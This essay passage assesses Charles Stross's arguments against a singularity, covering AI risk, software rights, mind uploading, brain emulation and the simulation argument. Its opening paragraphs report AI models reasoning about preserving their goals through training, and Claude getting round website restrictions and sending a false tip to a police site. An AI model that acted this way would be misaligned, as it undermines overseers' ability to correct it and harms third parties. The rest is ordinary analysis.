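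Apollo Research found something closer to Omohundro's prediction about protecting goals. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (October 2026), it reported that this model occasionally reasons, without prompting, about how its actions during training will affect later models. The model seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted, and Stross could fairly point out that a loyal servant might do the same. Apollo warned that the same reasoning would preserve bad goals just as well. If a model has misunderstood what its developers want, protecting the wrong goal makes the mistake harder to correct. However, a model's written reasoning is an imperfect guide to what causes its actions.

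Actions outside the laboratory are in some ways easier to interpret. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which Anthropic published on 9 October 2026, describes things Claude did on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, one version sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic judged the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

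Claude need not have had a motive of its own in these incidents. A system that keeps pursuing its task when it meets an obstacle would behave the same way. Stross had conceded that his machines might do harm by accident, but he treated this as a minor qualification. When a system gets around an obstacle in this way, the accident differs from a dropped plate because somebody put the obstacle there on purpose. The household assistant in the example above would be doing the same thing if it found a way around its off switch.

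In October 2026, METR, a group that evaluates AI models, reviewed a risk report by Anthropic. The company had claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (its models pursuing aims their developers didn't intend) was low. METR's best guess was that this was true, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. METR did not find that the models had dangerous motives. But Stross expected us to be safe because of what machines would want, whereas METR was reassured mainly by what the models couldn't yet do, and that reassurance weakens as models become more capable.

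### The rights of conscious software

Ethical questions gave Stross another reason to doubt that anyone would build a human-equivalent AI. If we value human life for its conscious intelligence, we have to ask whether a conscious machine would deserve rights before we create one. Stross asked whether shutting such a program down would be murder, and whether it would be genocide to evolve programs towards consciousness by a process that discards most of them. He called these questions "huge show-stoppers", and also said he didn't want to be sued for maintenance by an abandoned software project. He thought societies might restrict the research as they restrict destructive research on human embryos, partly for fear that cruelty to software would lead to cruelty to people.

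He offered the redirected self as a way out of this ethical bind as well as a safety measure. This solution is doubtful, because a conscious being that can suffer when its owner suffers has experiences that matter, whoever it takes itself to be. One commenter, objecting to another reader's plan for AIs without the unwelcome parts of sentience, asked, "you want to make slaves??" The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza later developed this objection, arguing that people who create AI with the moral standing of a human being should give it appropriate self-respect and not design it to sacrifice its interests cheerfully for ours. Many people object to designers choosing, for their own convenience, to make a servant want to serve, even if the servant loses nothing by serving.

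Stross preferred to avoid the problem by leaving consciousness out of the machines. In the comments he described it as a monitoring mechanism that uses a lot of resources and rarely helps with decisions, so he considered it undesirable in a tool. He expected academics to be the exception, but thought ethical rules would constrain them more tightly as they approached something recognisably human, and that they would have no profit motive to get around those rules.

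Other commenters doubted that ethics would stop anybody. One answered the idea of a moratorium with "Meanwhile, in China...". Another imagined a company with a very profitable AI and a dozen studies proving that it wasn't conscious. When a third said that ethical problems were irrelevant to the people building AI, Stross replied that they had been just as irrelevant to the people on the Manhattan Project. He wrote that saying something will happen because it is possible was a way of abrogating moral responsibility. This is a fair answer to anyone who would excuse the builders from blame, but it doesn't make them more likely to stop.

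So far, concern that software might be wronged hasn't stopped AI developers. In 2021 the philosopher Thomas Metzinger called for a global moratorium, until 2050, on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it, because the result might suffer. The leading companies went on building larger models. Most people don't believe that these models are conscious, and Stross sees no reason to think so either, which explains much of the lack of resistance. However capable the systems are, the moral objection he describes can stop development only if enough people come to believe that software can be wronged.

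Some companies have taken the possibility seriously without slowing down. Anthropic announced a research programme on model welfare in April 2025, and that August it gave two of its models the ability to end persistently abusive conversations. In November 2025 it promised to keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. This is relevant to Stross's question about murder, because retiring a model whose weights are stored is more like suspending it than destroying it. These steps cost little compared with training a model, and a company can take all of them while building its next one.

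Some legislators have moved in the opposite direction from the one Stross imagined. In 2022 Idaho passed a law that denies personhood to artificial intelligence, along with animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements", and Utah passed a similar law in 2024. Such laws would make it difficult for an abandoned program to sue for maintenance, but they don't rule out limits on research. British law, for example, prohibits researchers from keeping a human embryo beyond fourteen days, although an embryo isn't a legal person there. A parliament could similarly protect software if its members came to think software could suffer.

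The delays that have occurred had other causes. On 30 November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The delay was meant to protect people from the model, rather than to protect the model. Smaller-scale research continued, and forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

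## Second and third arguments: mind uploading and the simulation argument

Stross granted that uploading might work, unless mind and body are separate substances. His second argument is mostly about what would happen if it worked.

According to The New Atlantis' *Why Uploading is Impossible*, the philosopher Patrick Hopkins, himself a transhumanist, argued that uploading would not preserve personal identity. He thought the enthusiasts were the real dualists, because people who hope to move into a computer are treating the mind as a kind of soul. If a scanner copied a woman's brain without harming it, she would still be sitting in the chair afterwards while a program with her memories ran on the other side of the room, and it would be hard to say that she had moved. Someone who thinks a person is a pattern can answer that she now continues in two places. Which view is right would matter a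 great deal to customers but hardly matters for the singularity, since a program that thinks as well as she does could do her research whether or not it is her.

### The soul and the holy war

Stross wrote that uploading "implicitly refutes" the doctrine of an immortal soul, and that believers would fight to keep believing that their dead relatives are in heaven. Several religious readers told him they saw no difficulty. One Christian asked why a soul that goes with consciousness shouldn't follow it into a machine. Another reader suggested that the brain might be an antenna for the soul, so engineers would only be building a second antenna. Others pointed out that some Christians have never believed in a naturally immortal soul, and that theologians have long discussed intelligent beings without souls.

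Stross replied that if there is an immortal soul, either the machine contains a soulless imitation or the soul is trapped inside it, away from its creator. He expected believers to call the first outcome killing and the second blasphemy. If there is no soul, and the pattern of connections in the brain is what counts, he argued, uploading demonstrates this, and the dead have ceased to exist.

The second half of the dilemma is too strong. An upload with a soul and one without could behave identically, so a working upload can't show that souls don't exist. A widow could chat with a neighbour's upload and still believe that her husband is in heaven. But people could oppose uploading even if it doesn't refute their doctrine, and the first half of the dilemma gives them a reason to. Current brain-mapping methods would strengthen that reason. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) explain in *State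 of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that researchers who want a full wiring diagram have to fix a dead brain chemically and cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick. Anyone who wanted to upload before dying naturally would first have to be killed, and one commenter expected suicide to be the real religious objection.

The prediction of "a holy war to end holy wars" goes much further. A commenter on Stross's blog noted that assisted suicide was already legal in a few places and that nobody was proposing a holy war against Switzerland. On LessWrong, a reader called the prediction parochial because largely secular countries such as Japan and China could develop the technology. Others answered that abortion had led to violence, though nothing like a war. Another of Stross's commenters expected people to replace themselves gradually, with implants doing 10% of their thinking, then 20%, leaving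 no single operation to protest against.

Stross's follow-up post, "Federov's Rapture", traces extropian ideas to Nikolai Fyodorov, a nineteenth-century Russian Orthodox teacher and librarian who believed that humanity's common task was to raise the dead by scientific means. The example is awkward for Stross because Fyodorov was devout, and Stross expected devout people to fight such a project. In the LessWrong thread *[LINK] Charlie Stross*, readers complained that the post was guilt by association, and one asked whether all geometers must be vegetarians because Pythagoras was. They are right that the history is a weak argument against uploading. It is better evidence that religious traditions can produce supporters of such a project as well as opponents.

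In *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?* (2018), psychologist Michael Laakasuo and colleagues ran four studies with 952 participants, who judged a fictional scientist's decision to upload a mind. People who cared more about purity, or who were more easily disgusted by sexual matters, condemned it more. Those who knew a lot of science fiction, feared death or condemned suicide approved of it more. Concern for purity often goes with religious conservatism, so the first finding fits Stross's forecast fairly well. The finding on suicide doesn't fit, because people who condemn suicide should have been the most hostile if uploading were seen mainly as a way of killing someone.

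In *The dark path to eternal life* (2021), members of the same group surveyed about a thousand people and found more approval among those with a manipulative, Machiavellian personality. These are opinions about a story from people with nothing at stake. They suggest that many people would find uploading repellent for reasons that have little to do with the doctrine of the soul, but they can't show how many would take up arms.

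### A diver among dolphins

To support his point about competition, Stross quoted a long passage from Moravec's *Pigs in Cyberspace* (1992). Moravec imagined a distant future in which most of the inhabited universe has become a computer network. Its residents trade their work for memory and processing time, and those that earn too little shrink and disappear. Moravec compared an uploaded human there to a diver in a heavy suit among "acrobatic dolphins". Software has to present each piece of data as an object a person could see or handle, such as a gold coin for an entry in an account, and the human mind then has to turn the coin back into an idea.

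Moravec estimated that a human brain would fit in fewer than 10¹⁵ bits, and that a simulated body and its surroundings might take a thousand times as much. If residents pay for storage, the body and surroundings make up about 99.9% of an uploaded person's bill. Moravec expected people to economise by dropping the simulated body, and then by replacing their own mental processes with programs bought from the AIs. He wrote that the eventual result "could in no sense be considered any longer human".

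Stross used the passage to cast doubt on what people would gain from uploading, and it does that well. But the dolphins in it stand for artificial intelligences far more capable than we are. Uploaded people do badly in Moravec's future because something very like a singularity has already happened there, so the passage can't support Stross's forecast that there won't be one.

Hanson accepted that unmodified uploads would probably not be competitive in the long run. But he replied on Overcoming Bias that this leaves largely open whether uploads will arrive before powerful hand-coded AI, how long nearly unmodified ones would dominate, and how far from human the most competitive creatures would be. Uploads that arrived twenty years before such AI and ran at a hundred times human speed would have 2,000 years of thinking time before any serious rival appeared, which is long enough to transform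 an economy even if they eventually lost. As of late 2026, it looks fairly clear that AI will come first, because it is proving major theorems and nobody has emulated even a mouse. The long period of upload dominance that Hanson had in mind now seems unlikely, but the progress in AI that makes it unlikely also counts against Stross's first argument.

### Whether the body is the hardest part

Stross suspected that "the hardest part of mind uploading won't be the mind part". Human intelligence evolved in bodies and among other living things, and he warned readers not to ignore biophilia, the biologist E. O. Wilson's hypothesis that people have an inborn attachment to other forms of life. There is some evidence for such an effect. In 1984 Roger Ulrich compared 46 surgical patients and found that those whose window looked out on trees left hospital almost a day sooner than those who faced a brick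 wall. But these patients only saw the trees, and a good simulation could supply the same view.

The molecular biologist Athena Andreadis made a related point in an essay that Futurismic quoted during the 2011 dispute. Much of the brain interprets signals from the body, and without outside corrections it can misjudge them so badly that it hallucinates, as when amputees feel pain in a missing limb. A LessWrong commenter thought it obvious that anyone who can upload a brain can simulate a body for it. The commenter added that those who wanted to compete with AIs could retrain their senses to take in data directly, and everyone else could live in "digital reservations". Andreadis had anticipated part of this reply, saying that recreating the whole universe in virtual reality would put us "in god territory" and that somebody could still unplug the computer.

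Keeping one uploaded person sane would not require simulating the universe, however. Moravec noted that people begin to hallucinate after about twelve hours in a sensory deprivation tank, and he gave his uploads a simulated body from the start. Stross conceded that biophilia might draw people back to "simulations indistinguishable" from the real world. His remaining objection is an engineering claim that connecting a copied brain to a convincing body will be harder than copying the brain.

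The first interesting test has come from a fruit fly. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a model of a fly's brain running in a simulated body. The brain has about 140,000 simplified neurons, with roughly 50 million connections taken from a map of a real adult fly's brain. The body has 87 joints and moves in a physics simulator. When a virtual leg touches sugar, the program activates the matching taste neurons and calculates how the activity spreads. It then reads a few output neurons that govern functions such as steering, speed, grooming and feeding, and separate controllers turn those signals into leg movements. The new position changes what the fly senses, and the loop repeats every 15 milliseconds. In Eon's video, the simulated fly finds food, stops to clean dust off its antennae, and eats.

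Much of this behaviour didn't come from the copied brain. Eon took the walking controllers from an existing model trained to imitate real flies, and set by hand how strongly a given neuron turns the body. It described the visual input as "somewhat decorative", because it hardly affects what the fly does. Hunger, learning and hormones are largely missing. Eon called coupling the brain to the body a challenging engineering and scientific problem.

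A team led by Bing Wen Brunton at the University of Washington then showed that getting a simulated fly to walk proves little about the brain model controlling it. According to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, they connected the wiring of a nematode worm, which has about 300 neurons, to a simulated fly's body and trained an artificial network to translate between the two, and the fly walked. Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus said that a random network might have worked too. Eon's Philip Shiu agreed that his company's fly was not "a full blown copy". Earlier work without a body is better evidence for the brain model. In that work, the wiring alone reproduced much of the circuitry for feeding and grooming.

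Newer anatomical work also favours Stross. The Harvard neurobiologist Rachel Wilson said earlier wiring diagrams were "kind of a brain in a vat" (The Transmitter, *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*). Wilson and an international team mapped a female fly's brain together with its nerve cord, and traced which body parts the cells connect to. Most neurons that drive a muscle or organ get their strongest input from sensors in the same part of the body, and the brain's cognitive regions influence these local circuits only weakly. Nobody yet knows whether people are built similarly, but if they are, copying only the brain would leave out a good part of the circuitry that controls a person.

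But Stross underestimated how hard it would be to upload a mind. In September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a complete map of a male fly's central nervous system, the largest brain map so far. The map includes 166,000 neurons, according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*. A human brain has about 86 billion, roughly half a million times as many. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the largest piece of human brain mapped synapse by synapse is about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole. The cost of tracing a neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the worm to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. Even at $100 per neuron, tracing a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace.

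A wiring diagram also leaves out how strongly the cells act on one another and how they change with experience. To learn this, researchers have to record living brains, and they have not yet recorded every neuron at once in any animal, even the worm. Computing power is no longer the main obstacle, though Stross told a commenter in 2011 that chips were close to their physical limits. Zanichelli and colleagues say that a shortage of data holds models back most, and that memory and the links between processors limit the largest simulations more than processing speed does.

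They also distinguish simulation from emulation, which helps in judging other projects. A simulation reproduces what a system does, while an emulation does so through the same internal causes. A language model trained on someone's diary might imitate their style, but it would probably make something up if asked about a childhood holiday the diary never mentions. An emulation could recall the holiday or report having no memory of it.

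The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain scans from roughly 100 people over five years. Such scans can't pick out single neurons, so the model would be a simulation in this sense and wouldn't be any particular person's mind. Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* reports that scientists think emulation of a human brain is a matter of "when, not if", but probably a few decades away, which would be around the end of the period Stross was thinking of, or later.

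### Bostrom's fraction

*Pigs in Cyberspace* ends with an early version of the simulation argument, which Stross left out of his quotation. Moravec wrote that future minds would be so powerful that they would replay our whole history many times if they spent even an infinitesimal part of their energy on the human past. He thought the present moment was almost certainly one of these replays. Bostrom's 2003 version is more careful, and its three options come from a simple fraction.

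Suppose that a share *p* of civilisations like ours reach the technology for ancestor simulations, that a share *q* of those go on to run them, and that each one that does runs *N* on average. If a simulation contains about as many people as an ordinary history, then for every person with an ordinary history there are on average *pqN* simulated people. The simulated share of everyone is therefore

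*f* = *pqN* / (*pqN* + 1)

*N* could be enormous. Bostrom estimated that a computer the mass of a planet could run the entire mental history of humankind using less than a millionth of its processing power for one second. So at least one of his three options must hold: *p* is very close to zero, *q* is very close to zero, or *f* is very close to one.

Stross had a "sneaking suspicion" that anyone able to run an ancestor simulation would not bother with ancestors as primitive as us, which would make *q* tiny. He also asked whether it would be genocide to simulate a world whose conscious inhabitants commit genocide, and such scruples would lower *q* further. Both points are consistent with Bostrom's argument, because a tiny *q* is one of his three options.

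It would have to be very small. Hanson agreed on Overcoming Bias that few of our distant descendants would want to simulate us, but he said that what matters is this small fraction multiplied by their vast number. If *p* is 0.1, *q* is 0.001 and *N* is a million, then *pqN* is 100 and *f* is 100/101, about 99%, even though 999 in every thousand capable civilisations never run a simulation. To bring *f* down to one half, *q* has to fall to one in 100,000, and to bring it down to about 1%, *q* has to fall to one in ten million.

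A lack of interest among individuals may not produce figures like these. In a civilisation of a trillion people, if one in a billion is curious about the twenty-first century, a thousand people may want to run a simulation, and the civilisation counts towards *q* if any of them does. Stross's guess therefore requires something stronger than lack of interest, such as a ban that nearly every civilisation adopts and can enforce. Or *p* could be tiny, because civilisations die out first or because computers can't support conscious minds. The numbers in the example are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

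Bostrom's argument compares the sizes of two groups. It doesn't rely on the improbability of being a particular person, though one of Stross's commenters likened it to asking how likely it is that you, out of six billion people, are really you. Critics can still dispute whether people should reason as if they were picked at random from everyone with similar experiences.

### Whether anyone could test it

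Stross complained that the simulation hypothesis seemed "unfalsifiable, at least by the inmates (us)". Moravec had already conceded that we have no way to settle the question from our perspective. The physicists Silas Beane, Zohreh Davoudi and Martin Savage looked for a test in *Constraints on the Universe as a Numerical Simulation* (2012). They supposed that the simulators divide space into a grid of small cubes, as physicists do when they calculate the behaviour of quarks. Such a grid has preferred directions, and the most energetic cosmic rays would be the most sensitive to it because they have the shortest wavelengths. These rays might therefore arrive unevenly from different parts of the sky, in a pattern that reflects the cubes.

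A clear pattern of that sort would be startling evidence for a simulation. Finding none would rule out only grids of that type with spacing above a certain size. The simulators could use a finer grid, a different method, or a program that corrects whatever the inhabitants are about to measure. Stross is therefore right that the general hypothesis cannot be disproved, although particular versions can fail a test.

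In *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe* (2025), the astrophysicist Franco Vazza calculated the energy needed to simulate the whole visible universe, the Earth alone, and a low-resolution Earth that would still match our observations of high-energy neutrinos. In each case the requirement was impossible or astronomically large, and he concluded that no universe with the same physics as ours could be simulating this one. This is a strong objection to simulating a planet in fine detail, but the simulators' universe might have different physics. Bostrom's simulators also need to supply only what people notice, filling in microscopic detail when somebody looks through a microscope.

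It is also easier to find evidence for or against Bostrom's three-way claim than for or against the hypothesis that we live in a simulation. If our descendants were about to run large numbers of ancestor simulations, they would have good reason to reject the first two options and to suspect that they were simulated themselves. If they found instead that no computer can support a conscious mind, the argument would fail.

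None of this has much bearing on whether a singularity will happen. A civilisation could reach Bostrom's level of technology over ten thousand years of gradual progress, or have an intelligence explosion and never take any interest in simulating its ancestors. A LessWrong reader who thought Stross largely right about simulations couldn't see why he had brought them up, since nobody treats them as a reason to expect a singularity soon. One possible connection is that simulators might switch us off before we built machines that took a lot of computing power to simulate. But nobody knows how much computing power the simulators would have available, and a forecaster would have to study the same chips, research and investment whether or not the world is a simulation.
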